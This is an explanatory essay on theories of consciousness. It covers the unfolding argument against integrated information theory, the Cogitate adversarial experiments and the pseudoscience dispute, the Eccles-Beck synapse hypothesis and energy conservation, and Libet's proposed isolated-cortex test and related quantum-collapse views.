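The two devices give the same answers for all eight possible sequences of three inputs, but according to the theory only the loop has any experience. In the loop, the present state and the input fix the next state, so p is 1. If noise replaces the signal from B to A, A's next state is equally likely to be either of two values, so q is 0.5 and the cut gives a value of 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Cutting the signal from A to B also gives one bit. Every cut gives a value above zero, so φ is above zero and the loop has a little experience. In the row of gates, no signals run from later gates back to earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. This means q equals p, the logarithm is zero, and φ is zero. No set of units in the row is conscious, so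 Φ is zero as well.

The same method works for much bigger networks. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proves that any network in a broad class, with n units running for T steps, has a loop-free equivalent with n(T + 1) units and no integrated information. For ten units and a hundred steps, the equivalent has 1,010 units. An unrolled brain would be too large to fit inside a skull, which is one reason Doerig and colleagues expect real brains to have loops. They think measures inspired by Φ may therefore track consciousness in people even if the theory is wrong about what consciousness is.

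Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rest on reports.
2. For any system with loops, there could be a loop-free system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart, unless it looks inside them.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.

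IIT's supporters can't grant that the loop-free system may be conscious without conceding that their theory is false, but nothing except the theory itself could show that the system isn't conscious.

Doerig and colleagues also imagine replacing the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a loop-free implant that sends the same signals to the rest of her brain. She would still say that the drizzle of the rain is music to her ears, but IIT implies that her experience of sound has changed or disappeared. In an appendix, they describe a machine that reports seeing a cat while the theory implies that it is smelling ham.

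The implant and the row of gates both resemble zombies, but they are less speculative. The row of gates differs physically from the loop, and anyone with a few electronic parts could build it.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

IIT's defenders have attacked most of these premises. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, objected to the argument's functionalist and behaviourist outlook. According to a blog summary, SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they amended the argument's claims by adding, in effect, "except for consciousness". On this view, two systems with the same outputs may be indistinguishable in every other way and still differ in consciousness. This position is consistent, but it is also what Doerig and colleagues say makes the theory impossible to check.

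Niccolò Negro, another early critic, later joined Tsuchiya in a more ambitious reply. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) argues that the reasoning would rule out too much. Behaviour doesn't determine which algorithm a system uses any more than it determines the system's wiring. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and give the same result. If this made theories about wiring unscientific, it would do the same to theories about mental processes, and so to cognitive psychology. Kleiner had argued in 2020 that the premises would rule out any functionalist theory of consciousness, including global workspace theory, because a giant lookup table could copy a workspace's behaviour.

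The comparison with psychology isn't quite right. Someone who inspects two sorting programs can see which method each one uses, which settles the question. With the loop and the row of gates, everyone already knows the wiring but still disagrees about whether either device feels anything. Kleiner's version doesn't have this weakness, because workspace theorists could inspect every entry in a lookup table and still have to ask whether it feels anything.

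Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer Kleiner that if a workspace is defined by its function, the lookup table has one too. Usher and colleagues respond that the table and the workspace are different algorithms, so anyone who treats them alike has given up functionalism for behaviourism. Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that a lookup table contains a workspace, and nobody seems to have a good answer. The reply therefore spreads the problem to IIT's rivals without removing it from IIT.

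Usher and colleagues also doubt that loop-free networks can match the behaviour of networks with loops. This objection doesn't apply to Herzog and colleagues' version of the argument, which replaces the unrolled network with an ordinary computer simulating a brain. IIT's supporters hold that such a computer wouldn't have the experiences of the brain it simulates.

Albantakis puts most weight on first-person experience. Healthy adults know that they are conscious, which gives them a reason to trust other people's reports, but this reason doesn't extend to a machine built to imitate people. This is a fair reason to discount the row of gates, but it doesn't help with the implant. Suppose an IIT theorist volunteered for the operation. The parts of her brain that notice, remember and describe sounds would receive the same signals as before, so she would wake from the anaesthetic and say that she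 could hear perfectly well. If the theory is right, she would be mistaken and have no way to find out.

Herzog and colleagues conclude from this that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal and undermines its own axioms, which rest on what people report about their experience. IIT's supporters can reply, as identity theorists do, that the experience is the causal structure and so helps move the speaker's lips. But a loop-free copy of Tononi would write down the same five axioms with the same confidence. IIT therefore also faces the paradox of phenomenal judgment, even though its creators call themselves physicalists.

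Usher and colleagues would rather set the exotic machines aside and test theories on people first. This is sensible advice for running experiments, but in human brains, loops and the functions they perform nearly always occur together. Evidence from people that experience goes with loops in brains like ours is therefore equally good evidence that it goes with the functions those loops perform.

### The Cogitate experiments

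The largest test of IIT so far was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*. Tononi took part for IIT and Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace theory. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers committed to neither theory, collected and analysed the data.

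The consortium tested 256 people. Of these, 120 lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow, 102 sat under sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, from three angles and for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for a couple of target pictures in each block. Most pictures needed no response, which helped separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to the task. The consortium developed its analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

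| What the researchers looked for | IIT's prediction | The workspace theory's prediction | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone is seeing | Best at the back of the brain | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed the category of a picture. Its orientation showed up at the back but was mostly missing from the prefrontal cortex. |
| How the brain maintains the experience | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture does | Brief ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted. There was generally no ignition when the picture disappeared. |
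| Which areas synchronise | Early visual areas with later ones at the back, throughout | Later visual areas with the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back. Frontal and early visual areas synchronised in a way that depended on the picture. |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, for about as long as the picture was on the screen. It was about 70 per cent accurate using prefrontal activity, and only for a few tenths of a second.

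Each theory therefore got something right but got an important prediction wrong. For IIT, the serious failure was the missing synchrony, because the theory ties consciousness to connections. Its supporters had already said that the decoding test wasn't critical, since what an outside observer can decode isn't what the system specifies for itself. For the workspace theory, the serious failure was the missing ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, points out that the equipment can hardly explain this, as the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared.

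The experiment did not measure Φ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain each core would be found. IIT's supporters believe that the region with the highest φ is probably at the back of the cortex, but nobody has confirmed this by calculation. This belief is an auxiliary assumption, and the consortium foresaw that supporters could drop it and keep the axioms, the postulates and the formula.

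The successes at the back of the brain also support the theory less than they seem to, because supporters of theories like Lamme's expect much the same. And since everyone saw every picture clearly, the study compared experiences of different things rather than seeing with not seeing. Its results don't help determine whether an inactive grid is conscious or whether the woman with the implant can hear.

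### The charge of pseudoscience

The quarrel began before the *Nature* paper came out. The consortium presented early results at an event in New York in June 2023, and some reporters described IIT as the winner. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the neuroscientist Megan Peters was angry that the media called IIT "leading" or "well-established" when dozens of theories exist. Her former mentor, Hakwan Lau, began drafting a protest.

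More than 100 academics signed the letter, which appeared online that September and called the theory pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), they complained that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that if the theory were true, even plants might be slightly conscious. They also spoke of a duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation". In March 2025 the critics argued more fully in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle.

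Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, writing that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". They described the attack as a symptom of a crisis in the dominant view, which equates consciousness with computation. They said that IIT accounts for experience in "objective, testable terms" and pointed to decades of mathematical and experimental work. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge separately in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute.

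Some of the disagreement arises because people use the name "integrated information theory" for several claims. The claim that lasting synchrony at the back of the brain accompanies seeing was testable, and it failed. The claim that unified, varied brain activity goes with being awake is also testable, and has done well in tests. The critics are right that the universal claim, that all systems with the right causal structure are conscious and nothing else is, can't be tested. For a loop and its unrolled copy, the claim and its denial lead to the same observations, so no data can decide between them. If Barrett and colleagues are right that Φ has no defined value for a real brain, the formula has a more basic problem, because it doesn't yet make a testable prediction about brains.

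"Pseudoscience" still seems the wrong word. People usually apply it to theories whose defenders dodge tests, and Tononi agreed in advance to a test that his side partly failed. Applying it to IIT alone is also hard to justify. OHBM's *Keynote series Dr. Melanie Boly* (2025) credits Hoel, who had helped to develop parts of the theory, with co-writing the reply to the critics. Yet he and Kleiner conclude from their substitution argument that, if predictions and reports are independent, probably no current theory of consciousness is correct. They blame the way researchers test theories, not any one theory.

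By 2026 some senior researchers had lost patience with both sides. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) describes a paper in *Neuron* in which Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen conclude that such theories have not proved their worth. Other researchers are still pursuing tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride et al., 2026), published in February with Tononi as a co-author, sets out plans for experiments on monkeys and mice.

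### Switching off neurons that are already silent

One prediction of IIT sounds as if it could distinguish the theory from nearly every rival. According to IIT, a neuron that is silent but able to fire can contribute to experience, just as the inactive gates do in the grid. If an experimenter disabled the neuron, it would be equally silent but would no longer contribute, so experience should change even though brain activity doesn't. Albantakis wrote in 2025 that researchers were testing whether silent neurons contribute in this way.

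It is difficult to find out whether the experience changed. If the disabled neurons would have stayed silent throughout the trial anyway, every other neuron, including those that control speech, receives the same signals as before, so the person gives the same report. If she says that something looks different, some neurons must have fired differently, and workspace theorists can attribute her words to that change. For the same activity to produce a different report, experience would have to act on the brain in a way that physical laws alone don't explain, and IIT doesn't say that it does.

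## Eccles, Beck and Libet: a mind that acts on neurons

In integrated information theory, experience has no power to change what neurons do. Interactionists say the mind has this power, and two neurophysiologists tried to say where it acts. John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for work on how nerve cells signal, thought that intentions act at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Benjamin Libet, best known for timing conscious decisions, thought that experience is a non-physical field and designed an operation to test this.

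### Elisabeth's question

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked René Descartes how a soul could make a body move. Descartes believed that bodies take up space, and that a soul thinks but doesn't take up space. Elisabeth objected that one thing moves another by pushing it, and a thing without a surface can't push anything. Descartes suggested that she think of weight, which moves a stone downwards without pushing on its surface. She answered that she would find it easier to believe that the soul was material.

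Some dualists avoid this by giving the soul a place in space. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, also separate Elisabeth's worry about how a soul could act on matter at all from the worry that doing so would break a law of physics. An experimenter can look for the effect of a soul without knowing how the soul produces it. Physicists used Newton's law of gravity for two centuries without knowing how the Sun could pull on a planet across empty space, because the law gave the size and direction of the pull. Dualists could likewise say which neurons the mind affects, and by how much.

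In 1977 Karl Popper and Eccles published *The Self and Its Brain*, a long defence of interactionism. Eccles later adopted Popper's statement of belief that a physical world and a world of conscious states act on each other. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* quotes this statement and gives Eccles's two main reasons for rejecting materialism. He thought that nothing in classical physics implies that feelings exist. He also thought that if feelings never affected behaviour, evolution could not explain why the two match so closely.

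### The conservation of energy

The objection from physics goes back to Gottfried Leibniz. As he told the story, Descartes let the soul change the direction in which matter moves, but not its speed. Leibniz replied that colliding bodies conserve momentum, which includes direction, so a soul that deflected matter would still break a law. Later critics have mostly appealed to energy. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1991 that people widely regarded this conflict as the "inescapable and fatal flaw of dualism". The argument has two premises:

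1. If a non-physical mind influenced a brain, that brain would not conserve energy.
2. Brains conserve energy.
3. Therefore no non-physical mind influences a brain.

The energy in a living brain is never constant, because blood brings in fuel and carries away heat. Conservation means that the energy in any region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to the number of people in a room, which changes only when someone uses the door (assuming no births or deaths). At a single point, the law is

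∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0

where ρ is the energy per unit of volume, J is the flow of energy, and ∇·J is the rate at which energy flows away from the point.

Many dualists have tried to deny the first premise. Some say that the mind only moves energy around or, as Mørch suggested, returns energy that it received earlier. But if energy vanished at one point and reappeared later at another, the equation would fail at both points. Others say that the mind has its own energy. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, replies that this claim is meaningless unless someone can supply the mathematics of mental energy, as physicists can for every other kind.

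Pitts accepts the first premise and rejects the second. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws follow from symmetries, which are ways in which the laws of nature stay the same. Physical systems conserve energy if the laws are the same at all times, and momentum if they are the same in all places. If gravity were weaker on Tuesdays, someone could lift a weight on Tuesday, drop it on Wednesday, and get out more energy than she put in. Noether also proved the converse, which means that a conservation law fails where its symmetry fails.

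In an example from Cucu and Pitts, Susie wants to lift her arm, and her soul starts the movement by acting on neurons in her brain. It acts there and then, and not on the Moon or a century earlier, so matter in her brain briefly behaves differently from matter elsewhere. The equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = −∂ℒ/∂t

where ℒ is the function from which physicists derive the equations of motion, and the term on the right is non-zero only if something outside the physical fields makes that function vary with time. It is zero in refrigerators, stars and Susie's elbow, and the ordinary law holds there. Inside her brain, for a moment, the law fails.

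Interactionists should therefore expect a small, local breach of energy conservation in the brain, and anyone who assumes there is none is assuming that interactionism is false. Evidence that steam engines conserve energy doesn't help, because interactionists and their opponents both expect it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Leonhard Euler, the leading physicist of the mid-18th century, was the first to write down local conservation laws, and he firmly believed that souls act on bodies. Physics would survive such a breach, contrary to what the philosopher Mario Bunge feared, because engineers routinely study machines that something outside is pushing.

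This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that school physics refutes dualism. The long record of conservation still matters, though, because a law without exceptions is simpler than one with an exception for brains, and that is a reason to give the exception a low prior probability. Cucu and Pitts more or less grant this. They say that without arguments for interactionism, refusing to extend the law to brains would be as unreasonable as refusing to extend it to Venus. How much weight the record carries therefore depends on how good those arguments are.

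Pitts thinks that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, poses a more serious problem. In the simplest case, where the mind's influence is a single number at each point in space, the equations allow it only if that number is the same everywhere and at all times. For a human mind, that would mean no influence at all. He leaves open whether the equations allow more complicated influences.

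Nobody could test interactionism by measuring a brain's total energy use. Suppose a mind adds a hundredth of an electronvolt with each nudge and makes a billion nudges a second. It would add less than two trillionths of a watt to a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Pitts advises critics to look at what neurons do instead.

### Carroll's argument from known physics

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) defends scepticism about any change to the known laws of physics to explain consciousness. He thinks physicists already know enough about what neurons are made of to justify this scepticism. He relies on the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It doesn't cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but it does cover the electrons, protons and neutrons in a brain.

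Carroll's main evidence is that experiments have confirmed the theory when particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electronvolts, while the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². For the theory to fail in the brain, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of more than a billion. The brain's size and complexity make no difference, in Carroll's view, because the theory already implies what any arrangement of these particles will do, and anyone who rejects that implication has to change the theory. Experiments would have found any undiscovered field strong enough to affect neurons long ago.

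Eccles and Libet could agree with Carroll about undiscovered physical fields, since neither was proposing one. Carroll recognises that someone might propose a mental influence that doesn't follow the rules of quantum field theory and never shows up in equipment without a mind. He asks anyone who does so to state exactly how this influence changes the equations, which is a fair demand that no dualist has met.

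Some physicists are less confident than Carroll. *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), written partly in response to an earlier book of his, says there is "virtually no direct evidence" either way on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives significant credence to new laws connected with consciousness, but says that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly in a living creature, so any new effects must be very subtle.

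Nobody has checked the equations particle by particle in a thinking brain, but nobody has done so in most everyday objects either, and physicists don't doubt that the equations hold there. Carroll's argument is a strong reason to start with a low probability for interactionism, but evidence could still raise it. Suppose he gave it odds of one to a million. In the earlier invented example, each rise in a neuron's firing rate favoured the sharp hypothesis by a factor of 8, so seven independent rises in a row would bring the odds to about two to one in its favour. In practice, he would suspect a fault in the electrodes well before the seventh rise.

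### Beck and Eccles on the synapse

When an impulse reaches the end of a neuron, calcium ions flow in through channels. They can cause a vesicle, a small sac full of transmitter molecules, to fuse with the cell's membrane and empty into the gap between that neuron and the next. Physiologists call this exocytosis. The transmitter then makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

Bernard Katz described in his Nobel lecture how he and Paul Fatt discovered that transmitter comes in packets. Resting muscle fibres showed electrical blips of about half a millivolt at random moments, and each blip came from one packet. An impulse releases many packets at once. According to UTHealth's *Role of Calcium in Transmitter Release*, a hundred vesicles, each releasing one packet, could produce about 50 millivolts. Katz called a packet a "quantum", which is confusing here because he meant a large group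 of molecules, not anything to do with quantum mechanics.

In the cortex, a nerve impulse often releases no neurotransmitter at a synapse. The observed probability of release ranges from 0 to about 0.7, and Eccles thought this uncertainty left room for the mind to act. He supposed that the mind consists of units called psychons, each linked to one dendron, an anatomical structure in the cortex with many synapses.

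In a 1992 paper with Eccles, the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that an arriving impulse leaves part of the release machinery in an unstable state, separated from release by an energy barrier. In classical physics, a particle without enough energy to get over a barrier stays where it is, but in quantum mechanics it may turn up on the other side. Physicists call this tunnelling, and the theory gives only the probability that it will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004) lists the model's main figures.

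| Quantity | Value in the model | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the process | Above 10⁻² electronvolts | Below this, quantum effects are hard to tell apart from the random motion of heat. |
| Effective mass of whatever tunnels | Below 10 electron masses | Over a few nanometres, quantum effects outweigh heat only for something this light. |
| Duration | At most about 10⁻¹² seconds | Processes in cells take 10⁻⁹ seconds or longer, so one can calculate the quantum step separately. |
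| Probability of release | 0 to 0.7 | This agrees with what physiologists observe. |

The limit on mass excludes calcium ions, which are about 73,000 times as heavy as an electron. Beck and Eccles (1998), in *Quantum Processes in the Brain*, describe the trigger as the transfer of an electron in the synaptic membrane. *The Eccles-Beck Approach* brings in quantum mechanics for a different reason. A calcium ion passes through a channel less than a nanometre wide, which makes its direction so uncertain that quantum theory doesn't determine whether it will reach the trigger site.

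So far this is a theory of synapses that a materialist could accept in full. Beck and Eccles add the mind with one further claim, that an intention "becomes neurally effective by momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis". Closer To Truth's *Beck-Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes the rest of the sentence, which places the effect "in selected cortical areas". The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Beck and Eccles gave no further justification for the claim.

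### What an experimenter would have to measure

Suppose that a synapse releases a vesicle with probability p when a person has no particular intention, and with probability p + d when she intends to move. An experimenter records n impulses in each condition. She should count about nd more releases when the person intends to move, but chance alone makes the difference between the two counts vary by about √(2np(1 − p)). If she wants the rise to be three times as large as this chance variation, she needs

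n ≈ 18p(1 − p)/d²

If p is 0.2 and there are ten impulses a second, detecting a rise of 0.1 would take about 290 impulses in each condition, or half a minute. Detecting a rise of 0.01 would take about 29,000 impulses, or 48 minutes. Detecting a rise of 0.001 would take nearly three million impulses, and the person would have to keep intending to move for 80 hours.

Beck and Eccles didn't say how large d is. Their hypothesis implies that the probability rises, which is more than most dualists have offered. But if an experimenter finds no rise, a defender can always say that it was too small to detect. A minimum value for d would fix this, and so would a list of the selected areas.

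A rise in the probability of release wouldn't be enough to show that the mind had caused it, because calcium left over from recent impulses and chemicals from other neurons can have the same effect. Materialists also expect some probabilities to change when someone is about to move, since brain activity is different then. Unlike materialists, Beck and Eccles predict that release becomes more frequent even when the calcium, the recent impulses and the chemical surroundings are all the same.

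This prediction seems to be untested. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, revised in 2024, reports no measurement of it. Neuroscientists can use fluorescent sensors to watch transmitter release at single synapses in living mice, so a crude test may be possible, but nobody can yet hold everything else about a synapse constant while the subject's mental state changes.

### Noise, numbers and altered probabilities

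The neuroscientist Peter Clarke used Beck and Eccles's model as his test case in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). He concluded that Heisenberg uncertainty is too small to affect how synapses work. David Wilson reached a similar result in a 1999 paper that Pitts quotes. He calculated that the smallest disturbance that could open a sodium channel, trigger transmitter release or otherwise produce a nerve impulse is significantly larger than quantum uncertainty allows. Wilson inferred that a mind would have to break laws such as the conservation of energy to influence the brain.

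These results are damaging to Eccles, who wanted the mind to act on neurons without violating physical laws, but less so to a dualist who agrees with Pitts that we should expect a violation.

Other critics doubt that quantum states survive in warm, wet tissue. Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes Clarke's view that molecular noise tends to destroy them, and that there was no evidence that they were involved in communication between neurons. But Beck's trigger is so fast that noise has little time to interfere, and opinion about tunnelling has since become more favourable. *Quantum biology*, a 2026 review, says that tunnelling can affect the release of transmitter. Even if Beck was right about the trigger, that would not be evidence that intentions activate it.

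The same goes for a more recent model by the physicist Matthew Fisher, in which calcium phosphate molecules carry quantum states between neurons and influence neurotransmitter release. It implies that different isotopes of lithium, which are chemically almost identical, should affect the brain differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions animal studies that support this. Comparing the isotopes tests whether a quantum process matters to neurons, and either result is compatible with materialism.

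Another problem is that a single synapse does very little, whereas the brain activity that goes with a thought involves thousands of neurons working together. Klaus Hepp, another physicist, objected that random events at separate synapses would most plausibly produce only a noisy network. Beck suggested ways order might emerge from the noise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the problem as unsolved.

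Suppose that 5,000 neurons each receive impulses at 1,000 synapses, with a release probability of 0.2. They will produce about a million releases, give or take 900. If the mind raised the probability to 0.201 at one synapse, nothing would follow. Doing so at all five million would add about 5,000 releases, well outside the usual variation. So a tiny influence could be enough if it acted on millions of synapses at once and somehow picked out the right ones. This makes the hypothesis stranger but also easier to test, because an experimenter could look for a small shift across the whole group.

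The objection that I find in Carroll's paper with the most general force concerns the probabilities themselves.

 Quantum theory assigns each possible outcome a a number called its amplitude, and the Born rule says that the probability of the outcome is the square of the amplitude's size:

p(a) = |ψₐ|²

If intentions change how often vesicles release, this rule is false in brains, and something like the following must replace it, where Mₐ stands for the mental influence:

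p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

Carroll calls this a "wild modification" of physics and denies that it is a loophole. Eccles hoped that the mind could act within the uncertainty that quantum theory already allows. No single release would contradict the theory, since any impulse might have released a vesicle anyway. But if the intention changed how often vesicles were released over many impulses, the frequency would differ from what the Born rule implies, and the rule would have failed.

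*The Eccles-Beck Approach* adds that a mind with this power could in principle send messages backwards in time. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements on them give matching results however far apart they are. Nobody can use this to send a message, because each result is random. If someone could make one result more likely by willing it, a distant partner would see the change in her own results at once, and in relativity a signal that outruns light can arrive before it leaves. (People who say that consciousness causes quantum collapse needn't change the probabilities, so they can avoid this problem.)

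### Libet's field and the isolated slab

Libet wanted to explain why a person seems to have a single, unified experience when billions of separate neurons produce it. *Conscious Mind as a Field* (Libet, 1996) describes a "conscious mental field" that emerges from suitable brain activity, unites it into one experience, and can in turn affect neurons, as when someone wills a movement. The field would differ from every known physical force, and no instrument could detect it except through its effects on behaviour. Libet didn't think of it as a soul, because it couldn't exist without the brain.

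Many materialists cite Libet's experiments, in which brain activity began to build up before people were aware of deciding to move. Libet himself believed in free will and in a non-physical mind.

Near the end of his life, in 1993, Popper similarly suggested that the conscious mind resembles a force and acts on the brain's electromagnetic fields, which he took to be the unconscious mind. Libet liked the comparison with a force but objected that conscious and unconscious processes both involve such fields. In his own experiments, the same kind of stimulation could produce either, and awareness appeared when the activity lasted longer. He also complained that Popper had said almost nothing about the mental force except that it interacts with the brain. This is a serious fault by Popper's own standards, because a theory that doesn't state the force's strength or location rules out very little.

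Libet did propose a test, in which a surgeon would cut around and beneath a small slab of a patient's cortex so that no nerve signals could pass between it and the rest of the brain, but leave it in place with its blood supply. The experimenter would then stimulate the slab electrically and ask the patient whether she felt anything, such as a sensation in her hand if the slab was in an area that normally produces sensations there.

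Her answer has to come from neurons outside the slab, which control speech. If she reliably reported a sensation whenever the slab was active, something other than nerve signals must have carried the information across the cut. Unlike most other proposals about consciousness, this one could be tested without assuming anything about which reports to trust, because any dependence of her words on the slab would be surprising in itself.

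A report could still have an ordinary cause. The surgeon might have missed some fibres, or the stimulating current might have spread beyond the slab. To check for spread, the experimenter could silence the slab's neurons with a local anaesthetic and apply the same current. If the patient still reported sensations, the current had probably spread. The patient should also not know when the current is on.

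Closer To Truth's *Libet's Conscious Mental Field* says that a negative result would disconfirm the hypothesis, and that nobody has performed the test. The test faces obvious surgical and ethical obstacles, and Libet called it "elaborate and difficult, though feasible in principle".

A negative result would be weaker evidence than Closer To Truth implies, because the cuts might damage the slab or stop it from producing the right kind of activity. Suppose that, given these risks, the probability of a report is 0.5 if Libet's theory is true and, to allow for leaks, 0.02 if it is false. A report would then multiply the odds on the theory by 25, while no report would only about halve them.

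### Köhler's electric fields

Activity might also cross the cut through an electric field from the slab. *Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* describes evidence that the electric fields around neurons can influence when nearby neurons fire. If the patient reported a sensation, a materialist could suggest that such a field had carried the slab's activity across the cut.

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had given electric fields a central role in perception. Lindahl and Århem (2016), in *Consciousness and Neural Force Fields*, compare his theory with those of Libet and Popper. Köhler thought the structure of what someone sees matches the structure of events in the cortex, and that these events influence one another through a continuous medium, not only along nerve fibres. He and Hans Wallach supported this with experiments on after-effects. After people stared at one figure for a while,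 a second figure looked smaller, paler or further away than it otherwise would have.

Köhler's fields were ordinary physical ones, so experimenters could try to disrupt them. In 1947 Roger Sperry made many vertical cuts in a monkey's motor cortex, expecting them to distort any electric field there. The monkey could still make fine movements of its hand and arm. In 1951 Karl Lashley and his colleagues put strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and gold pins into that of another to short-circuit the currents. The monkeys could still tell apart the shapes they had learned. A few years later, Sperry and Nancy Miner inserted insulating plates of mica into the visual cortex of cats, and the cats still recognised patterns well.

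Most neuroscientists lost interest in Köhler's theory after this, though the experiments were not decisive. Libet pointed out that currents could have passed above and below Sperry's cuts. Metal in salty tissue also builds up charge at its surface, which limits how much steady current it can divert. Still, Köhler's theory implied that large distortions of the field would disturb perception, and the animals' performance is evidence against that.

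The results have little bearing on whether the mind is physical. Köhler declined to say how experience and brain processes are related, although Lindahl and Århem argue that his account of after-effects presupposes that experience acts on the brain. But the method could improve Libet's test. A surgeon could slide an insulating plate beneath the slab and around its sides, leaving gaps only for blood vessels. This should greatly weaken any electric field that reached the rest of the brain, while Libet gave no reason to expect an insulator to stop his mental field. If the patient's reports survived the plate, the electrical explanation would be in trouble. (Whether one should then call Libet's field physical is a separate question.)

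### Recordings from a disconnected hemisphere

Surgeons already isolate large areas of human cortex. In some children with severe epilepsy, they disconnect most of one hemisphere from the rest of the brain and leave the tissue in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo, Marcello Massimini and their colleagues published scalp recordings from children who had undergone this operation. The children were awake, but the disconnected cortex produced large, slow waves like those of deep sleep or anaesthesia, and still did so months or years after surgery.

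These recordings suggest that Libet's slab might fall into a similar state, although nobody designed them to test his theory, and the researchers did not stimulate the cortex and ask the children what they felt. Libet held that only suitable activity produces the field, so he could explain a negative result by saying that the slab was, in effect, asleep. An experimenter would have to show that stimulation had restored activity like that of waking cortex before the patient's failure to report a sensation could be much evidence against the theory.

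Doctors also sometimes record seizures in a disconnected hemisphere while the patient behaves normally and notices nothing. So without nerve connections, strong activity in a large piece of cortex doesn't automatically reach a person's experience or speech. This is weak evidence against Libet, because a seizure is very different from the activity that accompanies a touch on the hand. A magnetic pulse through the scalp would be closer to what he had in mind and would need no new surgery, but it could set off a seizure.

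## Consciousness and quantum collapse

If intentions changed how often synapses release transmitter, as Eccles hoped, the Born rule would fail in brains. Others leave the Born rule's probabilities unchanged and suggest that consciousness makes one of the possible outcomes happen.

### Superposition and the measurement problem

Suppose a physicist fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron makes a single dot on a screen behind the barrier. After thousands of electrons the dots form stripes, but the stripes disappear if she closes either slit.

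Quantum theory explains this by giving each path an amplitude. At one spot on the screen, the amplitudes for the left and right slits might be 0.1 and −0.1. Physicists add amplitudes before squaring them, so the probability of a dot there is (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0. If each electron went through one slit or the other, the probabilities would add instead, giving 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The adding and cancelling of amplitudes is called interference, and an electron with an amplitude for both paths is in a superposition of them. The stripes vanish if anything, even a stray air molecule, records which slit the electron used.

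Between measurements, amplitudes change smoothly and predictably according to Schrödinger's equation. If the equation also applies to a detector at the slits, the detector ends up in a superposition of registering "left" and registering "right", and so does the brain of anyone who reads it. But people only ever see one result. Textbooks therefore add a second rule, that a measurement makes the superposition collapse at random to one outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule. The measurement problem is that this rule doesn't specify which physical processes count as measurements, or explain why a detector should behave differently from the atoms in it.

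Most proposed solutions to the measurement problem don't involve consciousness. In the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse, and every outcome happens in its own branch of reality. In spontaneous-collapse theories, superpositions collapse on their own, and do so faster in large objects. We can't determine by ordinary observation where collapse happens in the chain from measured object to observer, because every result that anyone knows about has already reached a person.

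### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who watches a detector in a sealed laboratory. If Schrödinger's equation applies to everything in the room, the friend is in a superposition of having seen two different results until Wigner asks him what he saw. Wigner found this absurd because it implied that his friend was in "a state of suspended animation". He concluded that a conscious being plays a different role in physics from a lifeless instrument, and suggested that consciousness ends the superposition.

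The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have worked out this idea in the most detail, in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), though they don't endorse it and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds interpretation. They noticed that two common objections depend on each other. Many physicists dismiss Wigner's idea because it seems to lead to dualism, and many philosophers dismiss interactionist dualism because physics leaves no room for a mind to affect the physical world. Collapse seems to leave that room, so neither objection has much force against someone who accepts both ideas, though this isn't evidence that the theory is true.

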